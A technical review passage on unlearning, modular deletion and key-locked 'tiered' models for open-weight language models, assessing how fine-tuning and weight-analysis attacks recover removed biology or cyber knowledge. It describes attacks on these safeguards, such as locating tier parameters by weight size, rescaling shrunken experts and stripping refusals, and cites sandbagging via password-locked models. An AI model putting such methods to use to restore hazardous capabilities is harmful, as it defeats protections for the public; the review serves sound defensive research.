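A drop of 15 to 23 points in ordinary biology, medicine or computer science is a large loss for a public model. RMU alone left Intern-S2 at 85.8 on the biology and health subjects. Jin and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that deletion removes knowledge while RMU only suppresses answers to the target test. They may be right, but the drop also means that REX removes a lot of ordinary knowledge along with the dangerous material. In the worst case, Gemma 4 with cybersecurity as the target, deleting the new experts from the cleaned model lowered its scores on WMDP and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 9.5 points each.

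The team also ran nine unlearning methods on the same data. Several damaged the models so badly that they scored near zero on GSM8K. Among the methods that left the models usable, REX had the lowest WMDP score in three of the six settings and came within 5 points of the lowest in the others. The best alternative on biology was usually RMU, which was tuned separately as a complete method. RMU left Qwen3.5 at 44.1 on WMDP with no loss on MMLU, while REX reached a lower WMDP score but lost some performance on MMLU. The main argument for REX is that after further fine-tuning, its public version had the lowest WMDP score of any usable method in all six settings.

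### Redirecting corrupted data in image classifiers

An earlier method, *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025), reverses the order of operations. It aims to repair image classifiers trained on wrongly labelled pictures when the developer has found only some of those pictures. REM adds new neurons to the network, then applies an unlearning method to the original ones until they fail on the known bad examples. It then fine-tunes the network on all the data to restore general accuracy. During fine-tuning, the known bad examples all activate the same selection of new neurons, while every other example activates its own random selection. The network should then relearn the errors from undiscovered bad examples in the new neurons, which the developer finally deletes.

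REM erases knowledge from the original neurons before training the new expert, because a network that already predicts the data well learns little more from it. In the invented network with a core c and a module m, suppose the core has already learned virology, so that c is 4 and m is 0. The probability of the right word is then 0.98, and a training step raises m by only 0.018η. Absorption therefore keeps the knowledge in the core, where the developer doesn't want it. If unlearning first pushes c back to 0, the probability falls to 0.5 and a training step raises m by 0.5η. The same step would raise c by as much, so REM keeps applying the unlearning objective to the original neurons throughout training.

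In one test, a classifier had been trained on tampered pictures to give a planted wrong answer when it saw a trigger pattern, and the developers had identified half of those pictures. The original network gave the planted answer 99% of the time. After five rounds of REM, it did so about 10% of the time, which is chance level with ten classes. The errors remained in the version with the new neurons switched on.

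It is less clear how much redirection contributed. Schoepf and colleagues scored each method by multiplying accuracy on clean test pictures by the share of corrupted pictures that the network now classified correctly. REM averaged 73.4%, while retraining from scratch without the known bad examples averaged only 48.5%, because the network learned from the undiscovered ones again. Schoepf and colleagues call redirection essential, but plain unlearning scored 56.4% and REM without redirection scored 69.8%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the method. Planted errors in small image classifiers are also far simpler than a field of knowledge in a language model.

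New parameters learn slowly, so REX instead copies experts that already contain knowledge of the subject. In four of the six settings, Jin and colleagues set the new experts' learning rate to zero, so these experts remained noisy copies throughout training. Training in those settings trained the router to use the copies and continued to train the weakened originals on general text. "Relocation" overstates this, because training moved no knowledge into the new experts.

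### Whether the original parameters are empty

The scores after deletion are the clearest evidence that they aren't. With the new experts removed and no attempt at recovery, the three models still answered 63% to 70% of the biology questions correctly. Some of this could reflect a poor match between the training text and the test, since REX can hardly move facts that its target data never mentions. According to *SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning, many WMDP questions depend on knowledge that isn't in the accompanying text collections. Only 46.1% of the correct cybersecurity answers shared even one long keyword with the collection (92.9% in biology), and many of those matches were coincidental.

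Yet RMU used the same collections and lowered the scores almost to chance. It probably did so by disrupting the processing of anything that resembles the subject, as its loss is designed to do, rather than by erasing facts that the collections didn't contain.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the new experts store the biology knowledge, mainly because returning them to the cleaned Qwen3.5 raises its biology score from 32.4 to 80.8 without any training. However, the result would be much the same if the new experts simply let the model bypass the damage from RMU. RMU altered only three of the model's 40 layers, and before RMU the model scored 62.9 without the new experts. When the new experts are restored, most of the routing weight for biology text in those three layers goes to undamaged copies, and the other 37 layers can use whatever knowledge they still hold. Restoring the new experts in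 only the three altered layers would show how much of the recovery comes from this bypass, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

Another of its measurements supports the same conclusion. With gradient masks alone, Intern-S2 scored 84.2 on biology with the new experts and 68.4 without them. Blocking those experts on general text and adding the routing penalties lowered these scores to 79.4 and 64.3. Deleting the experts therefore lowered the score by 15.8 points with masks alone and by 15.1 with the additions. The additions made the model worse at biology with or without the new experts, and didn't move more of the knowledge into them.

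One result does favour deletion. The team fine-tuned the cleaned public versions of Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 on ordinary instructions, leaving out life-science data. The models' biology scores rose to 63.0 and 64.6, almost exactly what they had been after deletion alone, so fine-tuning undid the cleanup but not the smaller loss from deletion. One would expect the cleanup to be reversed, given that *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that training on unrelated data almost completely reversed RMU.

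Even that loss may be partly reversible, because REX scaled down the experts it copied. An attacker could look for experts with unusually small weights and scale them up again. An attacker could also target the router. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed that unlearning in a mixture-of-experts model often teaches the router to avoid the experts that hold the knowledge, and leaves the experts themselves intact. Forcing a model to use the experts it used before unlearning recovered knowledge at a rate of 11%. The rate fell to 3% when the researchers had restricted how unlearning could change the router. REX also trains the router on dangerous text, so the same attack would be worth trying on its public models.

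In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) describe a more general test. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Learning some of these facts can't teach the model the others, so any it recovers must still have been in the weights. For RMU and the other methods they tried, accuracy on the remaining fifth recovered to at least 88% of the original model's. Jin and colleagues report no such test of REX.

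Low scores on a subject don't prove that a model's knowledge of it is gone, even when they closely match those of a model that never learned it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, then trained it to imitate a model that had seen only English until their outputs almost agreed. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the English-only model. A randomly initialized network trained to imitate the same English-only model had no such advantage.

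This suggests a more reliable way to empty the original parameters, which is to replace them. Lee and colleagues mix an unlearned model's weights with random noise,

new weights = (1 − α) · old weights + α · β · noise

and then train the damaged network to imitate the unlearned model on general text. A larger α destroys more of what the old weights held and takes more training to repair, while β sets the strength of the noise. On their language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the compute. A developer could treat REX's public version in the same way after deleting the new experts, but at that price most of the saving over a second pretraining run would be gone.

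## Releasing a capability locked behind a secret key

In most of the methods described so far, the public downloads a model without the virology module, while the developer and its trusted users keep the module, which may be a set of GRAM neurons, an adapter or a FlexOlmo expert. With a lock, everyone downloads the same weights, which include the restricted capability, and authorised users receive a secret key that switches it on.

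If the capability is absent, an attacker has to teach it to the model. If it is locked, the attacker can still do that, but has other options too:

cost of attacking a cleanly deleted capability = cost of reteaching it

cost of attacking a locked capability = the lowest of reteaching it, working out the secret and stealing the secret

A lock can therefore at best match clean deletion. Its appeal is practical, since everyone can use the same file and a trusted user needs only a very small key to run the full version privately.

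### Passwords in the prompt

The simplest lock is a password typed into the prompt. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such locks to study how well developers can uncover hidden abilities, not to protect anything. They fine-tuned a strong model to give good answers when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. Trained this way, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote code about as badly as a 1-billion-parameter one unless the prompt contained the password.

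The team then tried to restore the ability by fine-tuning without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one subject also unlocked other subjects, even those with a different password. Building the lock in from the start of training helped only a little, raising the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of two to four in a toy model with 18 million parameters.

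Larger models have not proved harder to unlock. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) restored full performance in password-locked versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a single correct demonstration, if it came from a task the lock covered.

These locks are weak for much the same reason as refusal training. The network can already produce both the good answer and the bad one, so an attacker only has to change which one it gives by default.

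### A key that rearranges the weights

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, moved the lock from the prompt into the weights. The key to their Tiered Language Models (TLMs) is a list of swaps that change the positions of weights but not their values. Each swap exchanges two attention heads or two MLP neurons from different layers. Swapping two neurons exchanges their rows of W₁ and their columns of W₂.

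The swaps involve about 5% of the model's weights, which the team calls the tier parameters. Anyone who loads the file without applying the swaps gets the public configuration. Applying the swaps produces the keyed configuration, and applying them again restores the public one exactly, according to McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, the download page for one of the team's research models. The page also includes the key so that other researchers can study both configurations.

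In the closest precursor, *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) showed how an industrial spy could smuggle a secret model out of a company inside a harmless one. They used a secret key to shuffle all the weights in each layer of an image classifier, and trained the network in its original and shuffled forms at the same time. One network with four arrangements of its weights learned four image tasks almost as well as four separate networks did. On one task, its accuracy was 93.8%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on that task alone.

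A developer can't add such a key to a finished model, because a trained network depends on the position of every part. When El Feghali's team randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary open-weight model, its MMLU score fell from 74.7 to 50.8. The developer therefore has to train both arrangements from the beginning.

### Training both arrangements

The first stage uses only public text. Let S be the tier parameters and R all the other weights. On the same text, the public configuration has loss ℓ(public) and the keyed configuration has loss ℓ(keyed). The two groups of weights follow different gradients:

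gradient for S = gradient of ℓ(keyed)

gradient for R = ½ · gradient of ℓ(public) + ½ · gradient of ℓ(keyed)

The tier parameters thus learn to work only in their swapped positions. In the public configuration they still run, but in layers where they don't work well, and R has to learn to function despite them. The public configuration therefore comes to depend little on S, so the developer can change S later without making that configuration much worse. SGTM and GRAM similarly prepare their cores for the deletion of modules by training the cores some of the time without them.

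In the second stage, the developer freezes R and trains S on private text through the keyed configuration. The quantity to minimise is

ℓ(keyed, on private text) + β · KL(P₀ ‖ P)

where P₀ is the public configuration's set of next-token probabilities before this stage and P is the current set, both on public text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of P₀ · log(P₀ / P) over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two sets agree and grows as they drift apart. The constant β, usually 0.1, sets how heavily drift counts. With a smaller β the keyed configuration learned more from the private text, but its earlier abilities suffered more.

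Because R is frozen, training on the private text changes only the tier parameters. But both configurations are trained on the public text, so a developer who wanted to lock away virology would first have to filter it out of that text. The method therefore depends on good labels as much as FlexOlmo does.

### Spanish, instructions and 400 invented people

El Feghali and colleagues trained one TLM with 180 million parameters on 18 billion tokens of English web text, and another with 650 million parameters on 65 billion. Models of this size have no dangerous knowledge worth locking, so the team used three substitutes for it.

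The first was Spanish, with the 650-million-parameter model trained on 4 billion tokens of it. Afterward, the keyed configuration predicted Spanish much better and English about as well as before. The public configuration got no better at Spanish and no worse at English. Given the start of a sentence about the capital of Spain, the public configuration repeated fragments of the prompt. The keyed configuration completed the sentence in correct Spanish, but said only that the capital is one of the cities in the province of Madrid.

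In the second test, the same model trained on a standard set of instructions and answers, and another language model judged its responses. The keyed configuration's win rate rose from about 50% to over 85% within 500 training steps, while the public configuration's fell to about 15%. The judge was probably comparing the two configurations with each other, since their win rates started equal and later added up to about 100%. If so, the figures show a clear difference between the configurations but not how good the keyed one is.

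The third test concerned facts about 400 invented people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. The team wrote each person's four-sentence biography in all 24 possible sentence orders. After about 27 passes over this material, the keyed configuration of the smaller model could correctly complete every biography when given three of its sentences, while the public configuration never completed one correctly.

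### The price of a key

Training both configurations at every step roughly doubles the computation needed for pretraining. El Feghali's team found that running the keyed configuration on only one step in 20 cut the extra computation to about 5%, with almost no effect on how well that configuration later learned Spanish. But the public configuration needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. If the two increases multiply, training a public model of the same quality would take about 11% more computation.

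The team compared the keys, which are tiny, to LoRA adapters with 1% as many parameters as the model, because an adapter of that size learned Spanish about as well as the 180-million-parameter TLM did.

| Model size | LoRA adapter | Key | Adapter size ÷ key size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 3 MiB | 5.9 KiB | 560 |
| 650 million | 11 MiB | 12.7 KiB | 859 |
| 100 billion | 1.9 GiB | 266 KiB | 7,378 |

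The key sizes assume the most compact encoding possible. The actual files are plain lists of swaps, so they are larger. The last row is only a calculation, because nobody has trained a TLM of that size.

### Several tiers

A model can have more than one key. Each key rearranges its own set of tier parameters, and a user at tier i applies keys 1 to i together, which gives that user everything in the lower tiers as well. The developer trains the tiers in order. For tier i, the quantity to minimise becomes

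ℓ(tier i, on its private text) + β · (drift of every configuration on public text) + β · (drift of each lower tier on its own private text)

with KL measuring each drift as before. The last term keeps a new tier from damaging earlier ones.

The team gave a 180-million-parameter model three keys and trained its three tiers on one language each: German, Turkish and Spanish. Each tier learned its language and retained it while later tiers were trained. The loss on English varied by less than 0.005.

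This suits a hierarchy of clearances better than a set of separate specialities. Three keys yield four versions of the model, while three GRAM modules yield eight. Someone cleared for the third language also gets the first two. If virology were the tier below cyber knowledge, a developer would have no trained configuration that gave a security company cyber knowledge without virology. The developer could apply the second key alone, but the model is never trained to work that way.

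### Three attacks

El Feghali and colleagues tested what someone without the complete key could extract. In the first attack, the attacker had half of the 400 biographies and fine-tuned every weight of the public configuration on them. For comparison, the researchers did the same to an ordinary model and to a TLM that had never trained on the biographies. All three models soon memorised the 200 biographies they were shown. None completed any biography from the other half, even after 100 passes, so the model that already held those facts had no advantage.

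The second attack used only part of the key, applying random subsets of the correct swaps, with 100 draws per subset size. Recall of the biographies stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key, then rose steeply.

This resemblance to a cryptographic key may depend heavily on the choice of task. A user with 90% of the swaps has only about 0.5% of the model's weights out of place, which was enough to destroy exact recall. Qwen-3-8B had ten times that share out of place and still kept about half of its above-chance score on MMLU. Broad abilities may survive a few misplaced weights far better than a memorised salary does, in which case a user with most of the key might recover most of a skill.

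Accuracy is also a coarse measure of progress, because the probability of the right answer could rise with each correct swap long before the model answers correctly. An attacker who could see this rise could rebuild the key one swap at a time instead of guessing it whole.

The third attack used weight size to look for the tier parameters. After private training on Spanish or the biographies, the affected MLP neurons tended to have smaller weights than their neighbours. An attacker who knew how many units the key involved and picked those with the smallest weights was right about 52% to 54% of the time. With three tiers, the best version of this attack that covered both neurons and heads reached 41%.

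El Feghali's team attributes the weaker signal to training several tiers. The signal may also be weaker because the three-tier training left out a small penalty on the tier parameters that the first two settings included. If that penalty acted on the size of the weights, it could have produced part of the fingerprint, and the penalty would be easy to remove.

An attacker would do much better if the developer had also published the model as it stood before private training, as developers often do with base models. Only the tier parameters change in that stage, so comparing the two files would reveal all of them. The attacker would still need to know which unit swaps with which. For 100 units of the same kind, the number of possible pairings is

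99 · 97 · 95 · … · 1 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁸

and a real key involves many more units than that.

### Unrelated facts and connected skills

The fine-tuning attack follows the same logic as the test by Deeb and Roger, who retrained models on some supposedly unlearned facts and checked whether others came back. They warn that facts that don't come back may still be in the model, for instance if it stores each one in a separate place. In a TLM, for example, the other 200 biographies were in the weights, because the key retrieves them, yet retraining revealed no sign of them.

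Testing a lock on invented facts may also make it look stronger than it is. Deeb and Roger's recovery of at least 88% was for facts that models had learned in pretraining. When they instead used random birthdays taught by fine-tuning, retraining restored less than 35% of the original accuracy for two of the three unlearning methods. El Feghali's biographies are also invented facts taught by fine-tuning.

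Another of their experiments supports the TLM. They taught a model random birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some of them, so the facts remained in the first half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%. Invented facts can therefore be recovered when training merely suppresses them, whereas the TLM's rearranged weights resisted the same attack.

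It is unclear whether they would protect a skill. The biographies give a clean test because knowing one invented person's salary doesn't help in guessing another's, but the parts of a skill support each other. Someone who learns half of a Spanish textbook can understand much of the other half, and lessons in virology or programming also build on one another. Deeb and Roger note that their test is hard to build for a skill such as coding, because practice on one part improves the rest even in a model that never had the skill.

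This also makes the comparison with password locks uneven. El Feghali's team contrasts its result with the small number of demonstrations that unlocked the models of Greenblatt and colleagues. But those models hid skills such as programming, where one good answer can restore the ability to give others. A fair comparison would put the same capability behind both kinds of lock.

For a skill, the useful measure is how quickly fine-tuning can teach it to the public configuration. One could compare a TLM with Spanish behind its key to an otherwise identical TLM that never learned Spanish, fine-tuning the public configuration of each on Spanish and counting the tokens needed to reach a given loss. El Feghali's team had models of both kinds but did not include this test in its attacks. The result is hard to predict. All the layers read from and add to the same running total, so a neuron trained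 on Spanish might still be somewhat useful in the wrong layer, and fine-tuning might make use of it sooner than it could train a new neuron.

### No proof of security

There are too many possible keys to try them all, but that is a weak guarantee. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet hobbyists break it by hand because they can use clues in the text to work out one letter at a time. El Feghali's team acknowledges that it has no cryptographic proof, and that an attacker with a lot of computing power might combine a structured search with an analysis of the model's weights and activations. The attacker could check a complete guess without any private text, since the correct key also gives a model that predicts ordinary English well.

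Guo and colleagues proved that, for their own scheme, deciding whether any shuffle of a network's weights performs a given task well enough is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. The result concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that the shuffle in a particular trained network is hard to find. A TLM's key also has a much more regular structure than an arbitrary shuffle of weights.

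Attacks on related schemes give reason for caution. Some companies want to run a private model on a customer's device without revealing it. The device's secure enclave is too slow to run the whole model, so they disguise the weights before sending them from the enclave to an untrusted graphics processor for the heavy computation. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that several published disguises combine the same few operations, such as reordering and rescaling the columns of a matrix. Their attack used the public model from which each private one was derived to produce a close copy of the private model. The designers of the disguises had typically declared their schemes secure after showing that a few obvious attacks failed. A TLM faces a different attacker, who has no ready-made reference model of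 this kind, but the evidence for its security also consists of a few failed attacks.

### One file for everyone

Even a key as strong as its designers hope can leak. It is a file of a few hundred kilobytes, so it is easy to share, and every user at a given tier has the same key, so it will be hard to tell who leaked it. The developer can't then change the lock on copies that people have already downloaded. A new key requires a new model, and the old model will keep working with the old key. By contrast, a provider that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor use and revoke access, as Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes open-weight models, points out in its statement *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

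A leaked module would be just as hard to recall. But a developer can keep a module on its own servers, whereas the locked capability is in every public copy from the first day. Keeping the key secret would not protect the capability if someone found a way to compute the key years later.

El Feghali and colleagues accept this partly because, they argue, withholding adapters or experts defeats the purpose of an open release and prevents outside research, for example on how the private capabilities work inside the network. But the lock also hinders that research. Researchers without the key can't run the keyed configuration, and if they could work out its capabilities from the weights alone, so could an attacker.

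They also argue that distributing learned weights securely becomes impractical as models and tiers multiply. But in their own comparison, the adapter is 1% of the size of the model, so anyone who can download the model can also download the adapter. A stronger argument is that a company can serve many kinds of customer more efficiently from one set of weights than from several. However, the company could get this gain in efficiency on its own servers without publishing the locked capability.

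The design allows a safer way to release the model. After the first stage of training, the public configuration already works and the network has not yet been trained on the private text. A developer could publish that version, train the tier parameters privately, and send the new values only to authorised users. Those users would download about 5% of the model instead of a key, and nobody else would have the private capability on their disk.

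## What fine-tuning attacks recover from modular models

Someone who downloads a model without its virology module can't switch the module back on, but can still train the core on virology. How much training this takes depends on what the core's weights contain. If some knowledge of virology remains in them, fine-tuning can recover it quickly. If none does, the attacker has to teach the subject from the beginning, as with any model that never learned it.

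### Reviving knowledge and teaching it again

The loss before an attack can't distinguish these two cases, as a small invented network shows. One of its neurons responds to virology sentences with strength a, and an output weight b turns the response into a score, a · b, for the right next word. The probability of that word is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·b))

Each training step raises b by η · (1 − p) · a and a by η · (1 − p) · b, where η is the learning rate.

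After full training, a and b are both 2. An unlearning method then sets b to 0 and leaves a unchanged, which puts the score at 0 and the loss at 0.69. A second network was never trained on virology, so its a and b are still at their starting value of 0.1, and its loss is also 0.69. The first step of fine-tuning raises b by η in the unlearned network but only by 0.05η in the untrained one. With a small learning rate, the untrained network needs about four times as many steps as the unlearned one to bring its loss down to 0.13, because the unlearned network's neuron still responds to virology and training only has to rebuild one output weight.

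Researchers therefore look at relearning curves, which plot the loss on the target domain as fine-tuning proceeds. They fine-tune the model under test and a filtered model on the same text, then compare how much each needs to reach the loss of an ordinary model:

relearning ratio = target-domain tokens the tested model needs / tokens the filtered model needs

A ratio near 1 suggests that the attacker had to teach the subject from scratch, while a ratio far below 1 suggests that fine-tuning revived knowledge already in the weights. Researchers can also test for revival without a filtered model by fine-tuning on text that contains no virology. If the model still improves on virology, the knowledge was probably already in its weights.

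Both tests can mislead. A model that is worse overall may learn everything slowly, which raises the ratio even though removal is no better. Facts that are stored separately may also stay hidden, like the invented biographies behind a secret key.

### Relearning biology after SGTM

Shilov and colleagues made this comparison with the 254-million-parameter models they trained on Wikipedia. They fine-tuned all the weights of each model on an equal mix of biology and non-biology articles until its biology loss matched the baseline's.

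SGTM's public version and the strictly filtered model, whose training data lacked medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology, each needed about 92 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model, which had lost only the articles labelled biology, needed 85 million. A copy of the baseline treated with the unlearning method RMU needed 13 million. Relative to strict filtering, the relearning ratios are 1 for SGTM, 0.93 for weak filtering and 0.14 for RMU. The team's step counts are all multiples of 25, so the two filters may differ by only one measurement interval.

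The original collection had 3.7 billion tokens, 3.7% of them biology, or about 137 million. To undo SGTM completely, an attacker therefore needed

92 million / 137 million ≈ 0.67

or about two thirds as much biology text as the collection contained. The training settings imply that the baseline went through the collection about 1.4 times, which makes roughly 190 million biology tokens counting repeats, so the attack took about half as much biology as ordinary pretraining had.

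The attack took 350 steps, compared with 9,689 for pretraining, and the batches appear to have been the same size. Anyone who had the text could therefore restore the baseline's biology performance with less than 4% of the computation used to train the model. Attacking the strictly filtered model took no more computation, so this limit applies to removal in general and not just to SGTM.

RMU did poorly because Shilov and colleagues applied it only to the MLP weights of three of the model's 16 layers, which presumably left most of what the baseline had learned about biology in the rest of the network. They list only one group of settings for RMU, and more careful tuning might have made it last longer. Other work had already shown that fine-tuning reverses RMU, so beating it by a factor of seven is a modest achievement and matters less than the tie with filtering.

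SGTM's public version was slightly worse than the filtered models on general topics, so it may have just learned more slowly. To check, the team repeated the attack on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, where their loss on general topics matched SGTM's final loss (step 8,500 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one). SGTM took about as long as the weakly filtered model and had a lead over the strictly filtered one for roughly the first 100 steps.

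General degradation therefore doesn't explain the result, but the check also makes SGTM look slightly less impressive. Its biology loss started higher than the weakly filtered model's, fell faster at first, and then followed the same curve. Shilov and colleagues infer that part of the removal was superficial, meaning that some of SGTM's extra forgetting before the attack added nothing to its tamper resistance.

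### A small attack on GRAM

To simulate an attack, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a fixed amount of text from each deleted domain and measured how far it recovered. In the experiment on research papers and code, they used 512 passages per domain, which is about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of the domain's 40 million training tokens. They made up to 200 passes over this text and recorded the best result on separate text from the same domain. The passages came from the original training data, which GRAM had trained on and the filtered models had not, so any knowledge hidden in GRAM's core had a good chance of coming back.

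For comparison they used MaxEnt, which starts from the fully trained baseline and minimises

w · ℓ(retain) − H(target)

where ℓ(retain) is the loss on text the model should still predict well and w is a weight. H is the entropy of the model's predictions on target text, the sum of −q · log(q) over the probabilities q of all possible next tokens. It is highest when every token is equally likely. The team ran 2,000 steps of this for each capability profile and used an automatic search to choose w and the learning rate.

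At 800 million parameters, fine-tuning reversed most of what MaxEnt had removed, while GRAM resisted the attack about as well as filtering did. Roland and colleagues give exact figures for the smaller experiment on children's stories, where they fine-tuned 26-million-parameter models for 75 steps on about 33,000 tokens from each deleted topic:

| Method | Deleted topics before the attack | After the attack | Increase |
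|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.780 | 0.870 | 0.090 |
| GRAM | 0.766 | 0.855 | 0.089 |
| LoRA on a filtered core | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.082 |
| MaxEnt | 0.840 | 0.983 | 0.143 |

The filtered models had never trained on the deleted topics, so their increase of 0.09 measures how much a short round of fine-tuning can teach a model that is new to them. GRAM's increase was the same. MaxEnt's was larger and returned it to the baseline's level, within the margin of error.

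GRAM's core does learn from some target-domain text during training, so it may hide knowledge that only fine-tuning would expose. Roland and colleagues varied how often this happens. When the core never learned from the target topics, the attack raised the ratio on them from 0.69 to 0.78. When it always did, the ratio rose from 0.89 to 0.97. The core that had learned from the target topics was already much better at them before the attack, and fine-tuning added about the same amount in both cases. If learning from more target text had left more hidden knowledge in the core, fine-tuning should have added more. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the second case had less room to rise.

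A small fine-tuning budget suits this purpose because revival tends to be fast, but it gives little indication of the total text and computation needed to restore a domain. Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited and expect that even filtered models would partly recover with much more text or computation.

### Why larger models look more resistant

GRAM's scaling experiment used the same half-million-token attack on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The attack had less effect on larger models, and this trend also held for filtering and LoRA. The design of the test would produce much of this trend even if size itself did not make open-weight models harder to attack.

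The outcome is a compute ratio that compares the attacked model with a baseline trained on the whole domain. Larger models train on more text, but the attacker's sample stayed the same size. At 50 million parameters, each domain had about 2.4 million training tokens, so the sample was equivalent to 22% of the baseline's training text. The share was 1.3% at 800 million parameters and 0.2% at 5 billion. From the smallest model to the largest, the attacker's share of the text needed to match the baseline fell by a factor of about 100.

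If every filtered model gained as much from each token as the baseline had, the attack would close about a fifth of the gap for the smallest model and almost none of it for the largest, even with no resistance in any model. Roland and colleagues make the same point and call the trend expected.

The number of modules may have had a similar effect. When the team divided a fixed amount of text among 20 story topics instead of four, each topic had a fifth as much text, so a sample of the same size made up a larger share of it. The ratio on deleted topics after the attack rose modestly, within a range of about 0.71 to 0.84.

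Comparisons between methods at a single size avoid this problem because every model of that size is attacked with the same sample. The finding that GRAM stayed close to filtering at all seven sizes is therefore more reliable. To learn whether larger models are harder to attack, researchers could let the sample grow with the training data, or count the tokens needed to reach a fixed level of skill. The second measure would be closer to what a developer wants to know. Larger models could well need fewer tokens, since they learn more from each passage.

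### REX after ordinary fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues report that REX is the only method they tested whose removal lasts through later fine-tuning. On Qwen3.5, the score on the WMDP biology questions rose only from 32.4% to 42.8% after 250 million tokens of general instructions. However, the developer did this fine-tuning with the removable experts still attached and deleted them afterwards. Someone who downloads the public version couldn't fine-tune it this way, because it doesn't include those experts.

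The same paper includes a fairer test of what an outsider could do, in which the team fine-tuned the public version directly on the same data. These are the WMDP scores:

| Model and domain | Public version | Fine-tuned directly | Fine-tuned with the experts attached, then deleted | RMU alone, fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 32.4 | 63.0 | 42.8 | 78.8 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 29.6 | 64.6 | 55.0 | 81.0 |
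| Gemma 4, biology | 33.6 | 55.7 | 41.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 28.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 43.5 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 26.3 | 35.9 | 29.8 | 44.7 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 29.4 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 37.6 |

After the same fine-tuning, the original models scored 79% to 85% on biology. Measured above chance, direct fine-tuning returned the public versions to between 57% and 67% of the original level. The fine-tuning data was not meant to teach biology, and the team had removed its life-science parts, so most of the gain must be revived knowledge rather than new learning. Fine-tuning recovered less in cybersecurity, 32% to 41% of the original level, but the original models were also less capable there.

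REX still has an advantage. The rivals that still worked as general models were also directly fine-tuned, and in biology the best of them scored 5 to 13 points above REX's directly fine-tuned version, where a lower score means better protection. In the paper's own comparison, which fine-tunes REX with its experts attached, REX's lead is 20 to 33 points. In cybersecurity, REX was ahead on two models and level with the best rival on Gemma 4.

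According to Jin and colleagues, leaving the experts attached helps because the router sends biology-related text to them, so the updates are made in those experts and are deleted with them. A related explanation, which follows the logic of absorption, is that the complete model already handles such text well, so training has little error to correct and puts little pressure on the other experts to recover from the damage RMU did to them. Under either explanation, the benefit helps a developer who wants to turn the model into an assistant without undoing RMU's effects. It doesn't hinder an attacker who has only the public version, because the experts have already been deleted from it.

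The team did not fine-tune REX on biology or cybersecurity text; every fine-tuning run in the paper uses the same general instruction data. They also did not test further fine-tuning on the final public version, which has been through the developer's own fine-tuning and deletion, although that is the version people would download. An adversarial attack would recover at least as much as the harmless data does.

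### Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning

A post-hoc method from October 2026 appears to do much better. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, reports that two versions of it showed no recovery over 100 steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

The method tries to protect harmless uses of a subject while changing how the model handles dangerous ones. Ronchetti runs harmless technical questions through the model and records the vectors h that enter a given layer. A standard calculation finds the directions along which these vectors mostly lie. With those directions as the columns of a matrix V, the method computes

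P = I − V · Vᵀ

new weights = W + ΔW · P

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and ΔW is the change that unlearning would make to the weights W. For any vector that lies entirely along the protected directions, P · h is zero, so the layer's output stays the same. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, the last quarter of the attention output matrices, covering 95% of the harmless activity took only 8% of the available dimensions on average. One version of the method trains ΔW as a LoRA adapter to predict cybersecurity text badly, and the other calculates it directly without training.

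On Qwen3.5-4B, the trained version cut the share of hazardous requests the model complied with from 22.5% to 3.9%, without making it refuse harmless ones. But accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from about 49% to 48%, so the model retained nearly all the knowledge those questions test.

This undermines the durability test, which tracks WMDP accuracy. Before the attack, the trained version answered 24 fewer of the 1,987 questions correctly than the original model, a drop of 1.2 percentage points. The test measured recovery by the number of fine-tuning steps needed to regain half of the loss, or 12 questions. An ordinary LoRA adapter trained without the protection had lost about 42 questions and regained more than half of them within 30 steps. Ronchetti's versions never regained half, but they had lost so little that an attacker had hardly anything to recover, and a difference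 of a dozen questions could easily be chance.

The change in refusals was much larger, but Ronchetti doesn't report how often the model complied with hazardous requests after the attack. That would be natural to measure, since 51 examples were enough to strip the refusals from Llama-3 models. One model, Granite-4.2-3B, did lose a lot of knowledge. The trained version's cybersecurity score fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its general MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. Ronchetti ran the relearning test only on Qwen3.5-4B, not on Granite.

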